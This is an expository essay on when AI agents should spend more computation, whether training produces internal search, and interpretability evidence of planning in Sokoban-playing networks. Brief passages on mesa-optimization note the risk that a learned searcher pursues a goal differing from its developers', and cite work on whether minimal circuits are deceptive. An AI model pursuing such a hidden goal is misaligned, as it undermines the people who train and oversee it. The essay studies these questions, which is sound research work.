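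Paglieri and colleagues state that their agent does not explicitly compute the benefit of a new plan. Training only rewards behaviour that approximates the right choice, so the agent follows a budgeting rule. When they added a penalty for each planning token, the agent planned less often and more briefly, but its score hardly changed. They suggest that, with enough practice, the network had absorbed much of what the plans provided. If so, training is a computation whose result the agent reuses in every game, and planning adds less as long as new games resemble the old ones.

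The best frequency also depends on the task. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026) compared planning once with replanning after each stretch of actions. In a maze, replanning succeeded in 89.6 per cent of attempts with at most 1,920 candidate plans, while planning once succeeded in 77.1 per cent with 9,000. In a task of pushing a block into position, with 1,920 candidates for each method, planning once succeeded in 48.6 per cent of attempts and replanning in 36.1 per cent. A fixed schedule could suit either task, but the two tasks would need different schedules.

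A good cue for when to replan can replace a fixed schedule. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026) describes an agent that works with a partner and replans only when the partner's behaviour contradicts its expectations. In one setting it replanned twice per episode and scored 1,533. Replanning at regular intervals used 43 replans and scored 1,490, while asking a separate language model when to replan used 119 and scored 1,480. Surprise is a sign that the old plan has lost value, but the agent does not calculate how much a new plan would gain.

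Unstable plans become a bigger problem when planning takes less computation. *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which an agent that can replan without using any computation revises its plan at nearly every disturbance, unless its designer penalizes it for the disruption each change causes.

### Crediting the rest of the task

Training can assign credit to thinking based on the action that follows it or on the outcome of the whole task. *Ares* (2026) takes the first approach. It trains a small model to choose the reasoning effort for each step, and the target is the lowest effort that reliably produces the correct action. This budgeting rule gives no credit to thinking that makes later steps easier but leaves the current action unchanged.

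*Think Fast and Slow* (Yang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) trained agents to choose among four depths of thinking, from an immediate response to a comparison of possible futures. For each step of a successful run, the method rewrites the thinking at all four depths and favours the depths that make the model most confident in the action it took. On household tasks and simulated science experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way succeeded 82.3 per cent of the time, using 1,641 tokens per task. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which gives every step of a run the same credit, reached 68.3 per cent with 4,367 tokens. On the household tasks, the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning used the deepest level for 77 per cent of its steps.

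In the science experiments, the agent trained by Yang and colleagues used the deepest level of thinking for 22 per cent of first steps and 7 per cent of later ones. The agent has learned which situations usually call for thought. This resembles planning ahead for a long task, but confidence in the current action measures neither the later benefit of thinking nor the price of tokens. Yang and colleagues also report that deep thinking rose from 7.6 per cent of steps in short tasks to 22.4 per cent in long ones. They give the same 7.6 per cent for all the science tasks together, so at least one of these figures is probably wrong.

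An agent can also reason explicitly about which piece of work to do next, as the agent in *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) does while building on earlier results. With three leading models on four benchmarks, it did better than direct control in every matched comparison at the main budgets, and it often kept improving where direct control levelled off. It also used more of its budget, which may account for some of the advantage.

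*PORA* (2026) comes closest to estimating the full value of computation. To create training data, it runs an agent twice from the same point in a task, once with a short reasoning allowance and once with a long one, and continues both runs to the end. The difference shows how the extra reasoning affected the final result and the amount of later processing. A predictor learns these differences, and at run time the system weighs the predicted benefit against learned values for the remaining budget. Because these two quantities enter the decision separately, this is explicit reasoning about the value of computation.

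Such a predictor still depends on the lengths of the tasks it learned from. If every task had 20 steps, it could learn the benefit of a reusable plan without learning that the benefit grows with the number of steps left. It would then undervalue the same plan in a 200-step task.

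## The compression argument, for search and for compute budgeting

Researchers built PORA's predictor to estimate the value of computation. Most training rewards only results, and quite different internal methods can produce the same results. Whether training would produce such estimates on its own depends on which kinds of program it tends to find. According to the best-known argument about this, which concerns search rather than budgeting, training on varied tasks favours one general search process over a long list of special rules because the search process takes less space to write down.

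Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) made this argument in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call the training process the base optimizer, since it searches for a model that scores well. They call the trained model a mesa-optimizer if it runs a search of its own, for instance over possible plans. They were concerned about safety, because a model that searches needs a goal, and that goal might differ from the one its developers trained it on. They mainly had reinforcement learning in mind, but *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) applies the same argument to models that learn by predicting the next word.

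### Rules, searchers and where they cross

The argument concerns tasks that require a complex policy. Chess is one, because it has far too many positions for a list of good moves, whereas a few simple rules play tic-tac-toe perfectly. One premise is that training tends to select simpler models. Developers may penalize large parameters, networks tend to fit simple functions even without such a penalty, and a network of limited size has to fit as much skill as it can into its parameters. The other premise is that a search process is a compressed version of the policy it produces, since the model stores a way of finding good moves instead of the moves themselves. Other things being equal, training should therefore tend to find search.

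Hubinger and colleagues add that the network must be able to represent a search process and that training must be able to reach it. Training may not reach it because gradient descent, the usual training method, changes a network in small steps that each improve its score, and a search process may bring no benefit until much of it is in place.

The compression premise compares description lengths, the number of bits it takes to write down a program or policy. Suppose tasks come in N kinds, each kind needs its own 50-bit rule, and a searcher that handles all of them takes 50,000 bits. The rules take 50N bits in total, so they are as long as the searcher at N = 1,000. With 100 kinds of task, the rules take a tenth as many bits as the searcher, and with 10,000 kinds they take ten times as many. If the searcher also needs 5 bits of guidance for each kind, the lengths are equal at about N = 1,111.

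Training on a single task can favour a general search program if the task's solution is long. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, a model receives a maze and must output a path through it. Storing the route takes at least one bit for every junction where the path could go either of two ways. If a general maze-solving program takes 2,000 bits, it is shorter than any stored route with more than 2,000 such junctions, so training that strongly favoured short descriptions could produce a solver for all mazes after showing the model only one. Random labels have no structure to exploit, so a model that must learn them can't use a description much shorter than the full list.

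Hubinger and colleagues also give a toy model that counts effort instead of length. They measure "optimization power" in bits, where each bit halves the set of policies still under consideration. Training has P bits to use, and the environment has N kinds of instance that each need a completely different policy. Building a searcher that contributes *x* bits at run time takes f(x) bits of training effort. Training has to spread what remains over all N kinds, while the searcher applies all of its effort to the instance it currently faces. Each instance therefore receives

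(P − f(x)) / N + x,

and the best design chooses *x* to make this as large as possible.

If the effort of building the searcher is linear in x, f(x) = kx, the total becomes P/N + x(1 − k/N). More search increases the total when N is greater than *k* and reduces it when N is smaller. The table gives the bits each instance receives when P is 1,000,000 and *k* is 1,000.

| Kinds of instance | All training effort on rules | All training effort on a searcher |
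|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1,000 |

The crossover does not depend on P, so more training does not move it. Hubinger and colleagues point out that the available computing power limits *x*. If the searcher can contribute at most 50 bits, search is still ahead at 10,000 kinds, but only by 145 bits to 100. As N grows further, almost all the effort on each instance comes from *x*, which may be too little to do the task well.

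### Objections to the toy model

When the researchers posted this part of the paper online as *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* (2019), one reader objected that the effort of building a searcher does depend on the environment. Many hard problems are easy in special cases. For instance, finding the longest path through a network of one-way links is hard in general but easy if the network has no loops. A searcher wastes run time if it ignores such structure, but exploiting the structure requires storing information about it. One of the researchers agreed that f(x) varies with the environment but expected it to vary much less than the amount of optimization each environment needs.

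Another reader questioned the assumption that every instance needs a different policy. GPT-2, an early language model, handled many tasks with a single method of predicting text. N should therefore be the number of different policies a system needs, which may be far smaller than the number of different problems it faces. If 10,000 kinds of problem need only 50 different policies, N is 50.

Readers also disagreed about whether search is ever necessary. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, combines a trained network with a hand-written tree search. One participant estimated that the network alone played chess at about the level of an International Master, which is very strong but not superhuman. One reader expected a large enough bundle of heuristics to reach any level of skill on realistic tasks. Another offered a counterexample in which two players take turns adding "A"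 or "B" to a string, and a cryptographic function scrambles the string after each turn. After ten turns, the string's first bit decides the winner. The scrambling leaves no pattern for a rule to exploit, and a random starting string prevents players from memorizing the outcomes, so they can play well only by trying the possible continuations.

### A measured crossover

In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) measured a crossover like the one the argument predicts, though between memorizing and counting. They trained transformers on sequences of balls drawn from a fixed set of urns, each with its own mixture of ball types. A network could memorize the urns and work out which one it was seeing, or it could estimate the mixture by counting the balls drawn so far, which works for any urn. Memorizing gives better predictions on the training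 urns, but the description of that strategy gets longer with each added urn.

With few urns, the networks behaved as if they had memorized them. With many, they behaved as if they were counting. The same pattern appeared in two other tasks, and a simple formula predicted which method would dominate:

log odds of memorizing = γT^(1−α) ΔL − ΔK.

T is the number of training steps, ΔL is how much better memorizing predicts the training data, and ΔK is a penalty for its greater complexity. The researchers estimated complexity by running several compression programs on the code and data that each method needs. With three fitted constants, the formula predicted the networks' outputs closely, with an average R² of 0.97 in a task on linear relationships.

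*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) found a similar crossover between idealized memorizing and generalizing predictors as the variety of the data increased. The number of training tasks also mattered in *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), where a model trained on 10 tasks got worse at new tasks as training continued, while one trained on 100 tasks steadily improved.

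These results support the idea that varied training favours short, general methods, but some of Wurgaft and colleagues' findings weaken it for large models. At intermediate variety, longer training moved the networks from the general method back to memorizing, although the time this took grew faster than the number of tasks. Wider networks also memorized more and behaved as if the penalty for complexity were smaller. The general method in the urn task is only counting, so the experiments don't show whether a short, general method for harder tasks would be a search.

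### Why compact solutions might be easier to find

In *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, John Wentworth (2022) gives a more specific reason why training should find compact solutions. A policy that needs fewer parameters leaves more of them free to take any value, so more settings of the network implement it and training is more likely to find one. In a network of 100 on-off switches, for example, a policy that fixes 30 switches is implemented by 2⁷⁰ settings, about a thousand times as many as the 2⁶⁰ for a policy that fixes 40.

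Wentworth also argues that search can be much more efficient than its critics suppose. Someone planning a trip to the grocery store looks for a free hour in a crowded calendar, picks a shop near wherever they will be, and leaves the details for later, whereas critics often picture a process that generates whole plans and discards the bad ones. Wentworth defines general-purpose search as a process that takes any problem from a broad class and returns a plan that solves it. Such a process needs heuristics to be efficient, but it can generate many of them itself by temporarily ignoring some of the problem's constraints. If it ignores the walls of a maze, for example, it can use the straight-line distance to the exit as a rough guide to which way to go.

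A search routine can also call itself to solve subproblems. Finding a route from Los Angeles to Seattle involves finding routes to places in between, such as Sacramento, and one routine can do both if it accepts any destination. Even a system trained to pursue a single goal therefore benefits from a search routine that accepts many goals, because its subproblems have different goals. The routine adds to the description length only once, however often the system uses it.

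Thane Ruthenis commented that the world also favours general search directly, because a system that keeps meeting problems unlike any it has seen cannot have memorized the answers, even with unlimited storage. Wentworth agreed that the original argument had left this out.

### The objection from fixed computation

Ivan Vendrov (2022) had argued the opposite in *Gradient Descent Doesn't Select for Inner Search* two days before Wentworth's post. Description length ignores running time. One of the shortest sorting programs shuffles a list until it happens to be in order, which is hopelessly slow. Programmers tend to prefer short programs because their own time is worth more than the computer's. Gradient descent instead adjusts the parameters of a fixed amount of computation. Vendrov gives the example of a network with at most 50 sequential steps, 100 million multiplications and additions per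 step, and 100 kilobytes of working memory. Any steps, operations or memory used for search are unavailable for running a better policy.

A large network, by contrast, has plenty of storage. A network with a billion parameters that stored just one bit in each could hold 20 million rules of 50 bits. Training would not have to replace a million such rules with a 50,000-bit searcher unless it strongly favoured short descriptions, and Vendrov doubts that it does. Wurgaft and colleagues found that wider networks memorized more, which fits this view.

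Vendrov allows for exceptions. Randomized mazes may have no shortcuts for a rule to exploit, so a network loses little by searching, and even a weak preference for simplicity could be enough to favour search. Vendrov also thinks evolution is a poor analogy for current training, because the plan for a brain had to fit into a limited genome, which favours compression, while gradient descent sets each parameter directly.

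Wentworth's post changed Vendrov's view substantially. In a comment on it, Vendrov accepted that generating heuristics by relaxing constraints was a strong reason to expect something like A*, a standard route-finding method that uses such heuristics. But Vendrov thought the argument from subproblems applied only to recurrent networks, which can pass information back through the same parameters, and not to transformers.

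Vendrov still rejected the claim that training favours compact policies. Developers usually train networks with weight decay, which shrinks the parameters, and Vendrov argued that this selects for small parameter values rather than short descriptions. If good policies left most parameters free, developers should also have been able to compress a model like GPT-3 by a factor of 10 to 100. By Vendrov's account, in 2022 they managed about a factor of two before performance fell sharply.

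Lucius Bushnaq replied that a policy that leaves half of a network's directions free already covers a very large region of possible settings. Those free directions also need not line up with individual parameters, so a developer could not simply delete them. Bushnaq described unfinished mathematical work suggesting that networks with fewer and smaller independent features occupy broader regions, which would link small parameters to a kind of simplicity. Vendrov said the disagreement depended on whether the two create roughly the same pressure.

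### What counts as search

Part of this disagreement is about what "search" means. Vendrov defines search as evaluating a number of candidates and returning the best one, so a process is more search-like the more candidates it considers. Wentworth's definition does not mention candidates. Oliver Sourbut objected that it could even include inverting a matrix to fit a line to data, which solves a broad class of problems in one calculation without comparing any alternatives. Sourbut would use the word only for processes that propose and weigh options.

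The argument depends on how search is defined. If search means evaluating many candidates, it is short to describe but slow to run, and Vendrov's objection applies fully. A search that considers only a few candidates might fit into a fixed amount of computation. But it needs good heuristics or a way of generating them, which makes its description longer, so there must be more tasks before it is shorter than a list of rules.

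Explicit reasoning about the value of computation may not be a search. A system that estimates the gain from another 1,000 tokens and decides whether that gain justifies using them considers only two options, continuing and stopping. This makes it less vulnerable to Vendrov's objection than a search over plans, but it also means that an argument for search does not apply to budgeting without further premises.

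### What changes when models can run for longer

Hubinger and colleagues expected a penalty on running time to work against search, because training would then do more of the computation in advance and store the results as heuristics. The toy model shows this effect if each bit of optimization at run time also reduces reward by the equivalent of μ bits. The run-time term becomes (1 − μ)x, and the crossover rises from *k* to k/(1 − μ). With *k* at 1,000 and μ at 0.5, search is favored only above 2,000 kinds of instance, instead of above 1,000. If μ is 1 or more, search is never favored.

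They even conjectured that the smallest circuit that solves a problem cannot be a mesa-optimizer. In *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, also from 2019, Hubinger argued that it might be one. A lookup table needs a new entry for every problem, while a learning algorithm stays the same size, so with enough problems the smallest circuit should contain a learning algorithm. One reader doubted this, arguing that building the right policy directly into the circuit should be faster than having the circuit learn it.

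The answer depends on what the penalty measures. As Hubinger explains in *Musings on the Speed Prior* (2022), counting the parts of a circuit also penalizes long descriptions, because every stored entry adds parts. But a strong enough penalty on time alone leads to a table that memorizes everything. Hubinger describes a model that simulates balls bouncing in a box. If balls mostly collide with their neighbours during training, the fastest model checks only neighbours for collisions and fails once the balls mix. A model penalized for length checks every pair, because treating neighbours differently would take extra code.

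Search in a transformer is slow, and it also takes more bits to describe. *Searching for Search* (2022), from the AI company Conjecture, points out that information moves in only one direction through a transformer's layers, each of which has its own parameters. A transformer must therefore store twenty copies of a routine that a search uses twenty times in one pass. If that routine makes up 10,000 of the searcher's 50,000 bits, the searcher grows to 240,000 bits. It is then shorter than a set of 50-bit rules, one for each kind of task, only when there are more than 4,800 kinds of task, up from 1,000.

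Reasoning models largely remove this obstacle. Every token they write passes through the same parameters, so a routine the network stores once can run at each token, with the earlier tokens as its memory. At Vendrov's figure of 50 sequential steps per pass, a 10,000-token response allows 500,000 sequential steps. Hubinger and colleagues predicted that a model able to save and recall information would be more likely to search, because it would have more time to complete its computations.

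Longer runs also lower the crossover if part of the effort of building a searcher is fixed. Suppose building any searcher takes 50,000 bits of training effort, plus 1,000 for each of the x bits it contributes at run time. Search then has the advantage when N, the number of kinds of instance, exceeds 1,000 + 50,000/x. A searcher that can contribute only 50 bits needs more than 2,000 kinds of instance, while one that can contribute 500 needs more than 1,100.

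Running time may still be penalized, but the developer now sets the size of the penalty. If the reward depends only on correctness, the penalty is zero. *Think Longer to Explore Deeper* (2026) penalizes wrong answers for being too short, so a model that answers incorrectly is penalized less if it runs longer. By contrast, *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) rewards correct answers more if they are shorter than the average correct answer to the same question, and less if they are longer. The case for search is therefore stronger for a reasoning model that can run freely than for a single pass of a network, though only experiments on networks' internal workings can establish whether they search.

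### Extending the argument to budgets

A parallel argument would favour explicit reasoning about the value of computation over budgeting rules if four premises hold: the tasks call for many different budgets, no short rule covers most of them, the machinery for estimating value is short or already present, and estimating it uses less computation than it saves.

Problems often call for many different budgets, but each budget takes little space to store. Choosing among 16 amounts of thinking takes 4 bits, far fewer than the 50 assumed for a rule about how to act. A 50,000-bit estimator therefore takes up less space than a list of budgets only when there are more than 12,500 kinds of problem, instead of 1,000. This comparison leaves out the bits needed to recognize each kind, but the model may need those anyway to solve the problem.

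Different problems may not need different budgets. In the earlier example with easy, hard and unsolvable problems, a single cutoff was best even though hard problems took a hundred times as many tokens as easy ones. Problems do need different budgets when the chance of success, the reward for a solution and the penalty per token all vary separately in training, and when a poorly chosen budget loses a noticeable amount of reward. If the loss is small, training only weakly favors storing even 4 bits.

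### A rule with two numbers

The premise that no short rule is good enough is harder to defend. The rule "continue until confident or until a cutoff" contains two numbers, a confidence threshold and a cutoff. At 16 bits each, they take 32 bits, plus a little more for the comparisons. This rule can give every question a different amount of thinking, because confidence rises at a different rate on each. One short rule can therefore be enough for a task that requires thousands of different budgets.

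The rule works because confidence already contains much of the information an explicit estimate would provide. *Learning to Stop without Learning to Stop* (2026) interrupted models partway through their reasoning, asked for their current answer, and measured confidence as the average probability the model gave to the answer's tokens. On average, more reasoning helped most when confidence was low. The gain fell sharply as confidence rose and was small once confidence was high.

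A rule that stops only when the model is confident does poorly when the model is stuck, since it may never become confident. *Early Stopping for Large Reasoning Models via Confidence Dynamics* (2026) tested a confidence rule with and without a cutoff of 40 reasoning steps. The cutoff reduced the computation that went into wrong answers. Tracking how confidence changed over time reduced it further at the same accuracy, but that is still a budgeting rule.

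Even a single fixed budget can be hard to beat. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (2026) compared one with a learned stopping rule on the Qwen3-8B model, using a statistical test to limit the risk of losing accuracy. In one setting, the learned rule saved 25.2 per cent of the computation on MATH-500, and the fixed budget saved 13.7 per cent. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, the learned rule saved 26.0 per cent and the fixed budget saved 31.1 per cent. In another setting, no version of the learned rule both passed the statistical test and saved computation, while the fixed budget saved 7.1 and 22.5 per cent on the two benchmarks.

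*OS-Pruner* (2026) proves that a confidence threshold can fail badly, using two states of reasoning that look equally likely to be correct but have very different prospects. Suppose the chance of a correct answer is 0.01 in both states if the model stops, and each further token subtracts 0.1 from the reward. From one state, a single token leads to a correct answer, for a reward of 0.9. From the other, the model writes 20 more tokens and is still wrong, for a reward of −2. If the two states are equally common, the best policy continues only in the promising one and averages 0.455. A confidence threshold must treat both states the same way, so it averages 0.01 if it stops and −0.55 if it continues. The proof shows that the ratio of the best policy's average reward to the threshold's can be made arbitrarily large.

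This excludes only rules that use confidence alone. If another cue, such as the type of problem or a recent rise in confidence, separates the two states, a slightly longer rule can use it. If no cue separates them, an explicit estimate cannot distinguish them either.

Training can make short rules inadequate by varying the penalty per token, the reward for a correct answer and the number of tokens still needed from one episode to the next. Confidence of 60 per cent may then justify continuing in one episode and stopping in another. The earlier table of 10,000 entries for four such quantities takes 10,000 bits if each entry is "continue" or "stop", but the inequality qv > λL can replace it and needs only two multiplications and a comparison.

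In training of this kind, the shortest accurate rule is the explicit comparison. Compression then favours explicit reasoning about the value of computation, provided the model can supply the chance of success, *q*, and the number of tokens still needed, L. Shared budgets and interacting subtasks can also favour explicit reasoning if their combinations are new each time, because a short calculation then replaces a table of combinations.

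### Where the estimates would come from

An estimator can be small if it uses what a capable model has already computed. *DeepJEPA* (2026) adds a small estimator to a model that predicts how its surroundings will change. After each internal update to a prediction, the estimator forecasts how much another update would improve it. The model continues only while that forecast exceeds a threshold, up to four updates. Re-FORC's forecaster, described earlier, similarly uses a language model's existing activations.

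In both cases, however, researchers trained the estimator directly on measured gains. DeepJEPA's training uses the difference in error before and after each update as the estimator's target. A reward for final results provides no such target, so training would have to arrive at the estimator through small changes that each raise the score. Hubinger and colleagues raised the same difficulty of reaching a solution when they discussed search.

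The machinery might instead come from learning to predict people. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a model must reason about optimization to predict people, since people often optimize, and that it could reuse this ability for its own tasks. One reader objected that being able to reason about photosynthesis doesn't enable a system to photosynthesize. The objection is weaker for mental skills, such as arithmetic. Still, a language model that can describe how a person decides to give up on a problem may be poor at predicting its own success, and coding agents have proved poor at predicting their own token use.

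Training could make this premise true by rewarding forecasts for purposes other than budgeting. For example, a model might have to state how confident it is, tell a user how long a job will take, or choose which of several tools is most likely to work. If 45,000 of the estimator's 50,000 bits are already needed for these tasks, budgeting adds only 5,000, and the crossover with 4-bit budgets falls from 12,500 kinds of problem to 1,250.

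### When estimating uses more than it saves

*Modeling LLM Reasoning Dynamics with Structural Representations* (2026) warns that an agent may use more computation estimating the value of another round of evidence retrieval than it saves by skipping the round. *A Full-Ledger Counterfactual Audit of Adaptive Reasoning* (2026) therefore compares stopping with continuing from the same point in a model's reasoning, and counts the computation used to decide between them.

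Suppose a model writes 200 tokens each time it decides whether to think for another 1,000. Even if all the thinking it skips would have been useless, this saves computation only if the model skips more than a fifth of the time. If the model instead used an estimate that took as much computation as a single token, it would need to skip useless thinking only once in a thousand decisions. The short tags in *ROI-Reasoning* keep this overhead low.

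A token penalty encourages the model to save tokens, but it also applies to the tokens the model uses for deciding. If a written estimate adds *m* tokens and saves *s* without changing the answer, the net gain at a penalty of λ per token is λ(s − m). A higher penalty makes the gain or loss larger but cannot turn a loss into a gain, or a gain into a loss. With no penalty, saving tokens has no value unless the model has a hard limit.

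Length penalties can also remove useful reasoning. *APR* (2026) criticizes penalties on the length of a whole response because they do not distinguish repetition from necessary steps. *Learning When to Stop* (2025) penalized only correct answers, measuring their length relative to other correct answers to the same question, but found that this could still shorten reasoning and lower accuracy. Such penalties can easily remove written deliberation about whether to continue, because removing it usually leaves the current answer unchanged.

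A model can avoid this penalty by making the estimate in its activations while it writes ordinary tokens, so token penalties encourage models to estimate internally rather than in text. But each forward pass has a fixed number of layers, so Vendrov's objection applies again. An estimate made in one pass is likely to be closer to the confidence the model already computes than to a simulation of the rest of the task.

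An estimate is most easily worth its computation when it governs a large piece of work. If a model is deciding whether to start another agent that will use 100,000 tokens, 200 tokens of deliberation add only 0.2 per cent. The agent in *Thinking Before Thinking* makes decisions about whole pieces of work, and its judgments of its results were more reliable than the confidence of the components that produced them. Its designers built in the decision step, so the experiment is evidence that such a step can be worth its computation, not that training would produce one. Training would favor such a step if tasks regularly offered large pieces of work whose value varied and was hard to predict from simple cues, and if the reward counted all computation, including that used to decide.

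## What has been found inside networks trained to plan

Sokoban is a common benchmark for planning, and several groups have used it to test whether training alone can produce something like search. The player walks around a small walled grid and pushes four boxes onto four targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable, and thinking before moving often helps.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a recurrent network on 900,000 levels. The network had three layers of memory cells laid out like the grid, and ran all three three times before each move. They gave it no model of the game's rules and no search procedure. Training rewarded it for placing boxes and finishing levels, with a small penalty per step. After a billion steps it solved 99 per cent of new levels, compared with 96 per cent for a deep network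 without memory and 84 per cent for a network designed to simulate possible futures.

The researchers then made trained networks take no action for up to ten steps at the start of each level. The networks received no new information during this time but could keep computing, and they solved about 5 per cent more levels of medium difficulty. A simpler recurrent network did not improve.

The amount of computation per move also seemed to affect how much the networks memorized. When training used only 10,000 levels, the full network did 6.5 percentage points worse on new levels than on training levels, while a smaller version, with one layer and one pass per move, did 33.5 points worse. The full network has only about 300,000 more parameters than the smaller one but does roughly three times as much computation, so the extra computation may matter more than the extra parameters. This might explain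 why the result appears to conflict with Wurgaft and colleagues' finding that wider networks memorize more.

### Plans that researchers can read and change

A network might benefit from extra time for reasons other than planning, so *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) looked for plans inside a network of the same design. The study used probes, simple classifiers trained to read a particular piece of information from a network's activations. For each square of the grid, one probe predicted whether the network would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. Another predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto it. Each probe received only the 32 activations for its square, but did far better than a probe given the puzzle itself. Together, the predictions usually formed connected routes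 from boxes to targets.

When the researchers held the player still for five steps, the network made 15 extra passes, and the routes they decoded came to match its later behaviour more closely.

To test whether the network acts on these routes, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels with a short and a long path for the player, and 200 more with a short and a long path for a box. They changed the activations to mark the short path as unused and the start of the long path as the route to take. The table shows the percentage of levels the network then solved by the long path, with the results of random changes of similar size in brackets.

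| Path changed | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's path | 94.6 (33.7) | 90.1 (29.8) | 98.8 (27.8) |
| Box's path | 56.2 (31.5) | 72.7 (30.9) | 80.6 (4.1) |

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran similar tests on difficult standard levels. Their box probe predicted pushes 50 steps ahead with about 90 per cent accuracy. Changing the activations sent a box in the chosen direction 49 per cent of the time. Changes that would have trapped the box tended to fail. The success rate rose to 82 per cent when the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success in any of them.

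The probe for the player's path also predicted well, scoring 72 out of 100 on a measure that combines precision and completeness. But changing the activations it read altered the player's move only 7 per cent of the time. A probe can therefore find information that has little effect on what the network does. Bush and colleagues were much more successful at changing the player's path, but in their hand-made levels both paths led to a solution.

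Taufeeque and colleagues also found a readable plan in a network with no memory between moves. The plan formed mostly in the early and middle layers, and the network had to rebuild it at every move. Some kind of planning can therefore fit into a single pass with a fixed amount of computation, although this network solved 59 per cent of medium levels, compared with 77 per cent for the recurrent one.

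### Whether this planning is a search

The two groups interpret the process differently. Bush and colleagues think it strongly resembles a search that works forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, extending several routes in parallel. In one of their examples, the network first plans a direct route for a box, then replaces it with a longer one because the direct route is blocked. In another, it changes which box will go to which target.

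Taufeeque and colleagues reserve "search" for a process that generates several plans, evaluates their outcomes and picks the best. They saw the network replace one plan with another but found no sign that it held competing plans at the same time or compared their values. The number of extra steps it needed to solve a level was also unrelated to how many positions A*, the standard search method, had to examine. They conclude with low confidence that the network does not search, because it might use heuristics quite different from those of A*.

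The evidence fits a process that builds one plan and repairs its faults. Vendrov's definition counts how many candidates a process evaluates, so under it this would be a weak form of search at most. Wentworth's definition requires only that the process can solve any problem from a broad class, and the network has clear limits on that measure. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced its output stage so it could play on larger grids, and it solved 64 of 484 levels that were larger than its training levels in both dimensions. In a series of simple zigzag corridors, it solved every grid up to 15 by 15 squares but none larger, no matter how much thinking time it had. A general maze-solving program would need more time for a longer corridor, but it would not fail beyond a particular size.

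### Walking in circles to gain time

The network that Taufeeque and colleagues studied had no action for standing still, and each move reduced its score by 0.1 points. Even so, it sometimes walked in a loop, returning to its starting point without touching a box. They recorded 13,702 of these loops on medium-difficulty levels, and most of the loops began in the first five steps.

The loops seem to give the network time to finish its plan. At the start of a loop, the match between the decoded plan and the network's later behaviour scored 51 out of 100, compared with 68 at similar times in other levels. The score then rose by 0.96 points per step during loops and 0.60 outside them. When the researchers made the network wait for six steps at the start of a level, about three quarters of the early loops disappeared. They also replaced individual loops with the same number of waiting steps, and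 in at least 60 per cent of levels the network's next 30 moves did not change.

Pacing in loops adjusts computation to the problem, and the network learned to do it without being instructed to. But this does not require an estimate of what more thinking would gain, since a rule such as "don't push a box until the plan has settled" would produce the same loops. A probe for detecting whether the network was in a loop did only a little better than guessing, which suggests that the network does not represent pacing as a separate activity.

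A good estimate of the gain would be useful, because extra time helps on only a few levels. With six waiting steps, 6.9 per cent of levels went from failed to solved, and 2.2 per cent went from solved to failed. On half of the levels, the network's score stayed the same, before any deduction for the wait.

Taufeeque and colleagues also trained new networks that could stand still to think for a penalty of 0.05, 0.07, 0.09 or 0.1, while the penalty for a move stayed at 0.1. Networks with a lower penalty for standing still did so more often and walked in loops less, but the total number of steps they spent on the two stayed about the same. A network that weighed the benefit of thinking against the penalty should think at least as much when the penalty is lower, and usually more.

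However, the total loss from waiting changed less than these penalties suggest, because training also discounted later rewards by 3 per cent per step. In a level that takes 30 steps, the 10 points for finishing are worth about 4 at the start, so each step of delay loses roughly another 0.12. Halving the penalty for standing still reduces the total loss per step only from about 0.22 to 0.17. The networks' behaviour may not have depended on this loss, or the change may have been too small to affect the best amount of thinking.

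### Networks that can choose to think

Other researchers have made thinking an explicit option with a known penalty. Hamrick, Ballard and colleagues (2017), in *Metacontrol for Adaptive Imagination-Based Optimization*, trained a system to steer a spaceship past up to five planets. The ship can fire its engines only once and must reach its target 11 time steps later. One network proposes how to fire, and a predictor, which the researchers call an expert, simulates the result. A "manager" network then chooses whether to fire or to improve the proposal with another simulation, up to a limit of ten. It is trained to minimize the final error plus a penalty for each simulation.

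With five planets, a system that fired immediately had an average error of 0.58. The best fixed number of simulations reduced this to 0.12 with a learned predictor and 0.07 with a perfect one. The manager ran more simulations on harder problems and fewer when the penalty for computing was higher. The sum of its error and penalty was typically 11 per cent lower than that of the best fixed number with the learned predictor, and 15 per cent lower with the perfect one. It did better even when simulations carried no penalty, perhaps because it could stop once it had a good solution.

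Choosing between two predictors was harder. The manager usually picked the more accurate one unless the penalty for using it was much higher, but only 9 per cent of the versions did better than the best fixed number of simulations. Hamrick and colleagues think part of the problem was a training term that rewarded the manager for keeping its choices somewhat random. When penalties were high, the manager should always have fired at once, but this term led it to keep running simulations.

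The designers built the search into this system by giving it a separate network that proposes actions and a predictor that evaluates them. The manager learned only a budgeting rule. Its inputs are the planets, the target and the results so far, but not the penalty for computation, and it outputs a choice without separately estimating the gain. The researchers trained a new version for each penalty, so each version's rule is fitted to one penalty.

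Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar (2024), in *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior*, gave a similar choice to a small recurrent network that moves through mazes of 4 by 4 squares. The network has 20 seconds to find a hidden goal and then return to it as often as possible from random starting points. A move takes 400 milliseconds. The network can instead imagine a path of up to eight moves, which takes 120 milliseconds, and then receives an input showing whether the path reached the goal. Imagining a path takes as long as 0.3 moves, so it is worthwhile if it shortens the route by more than 0.3 moves on average.

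After 8 million training episodes, about 30 per cent of the network's steps were imagined paths. It imagined more of them when it was far from the goal and just after it had landed in a new place. It collected fewer rewards when Jensen and colleagues prevented it from imagining paths, and also when they kept the number of imagined paths the same but shuffled their timing. The network had therefore learned when to imagine paths as well as how many to imagine.

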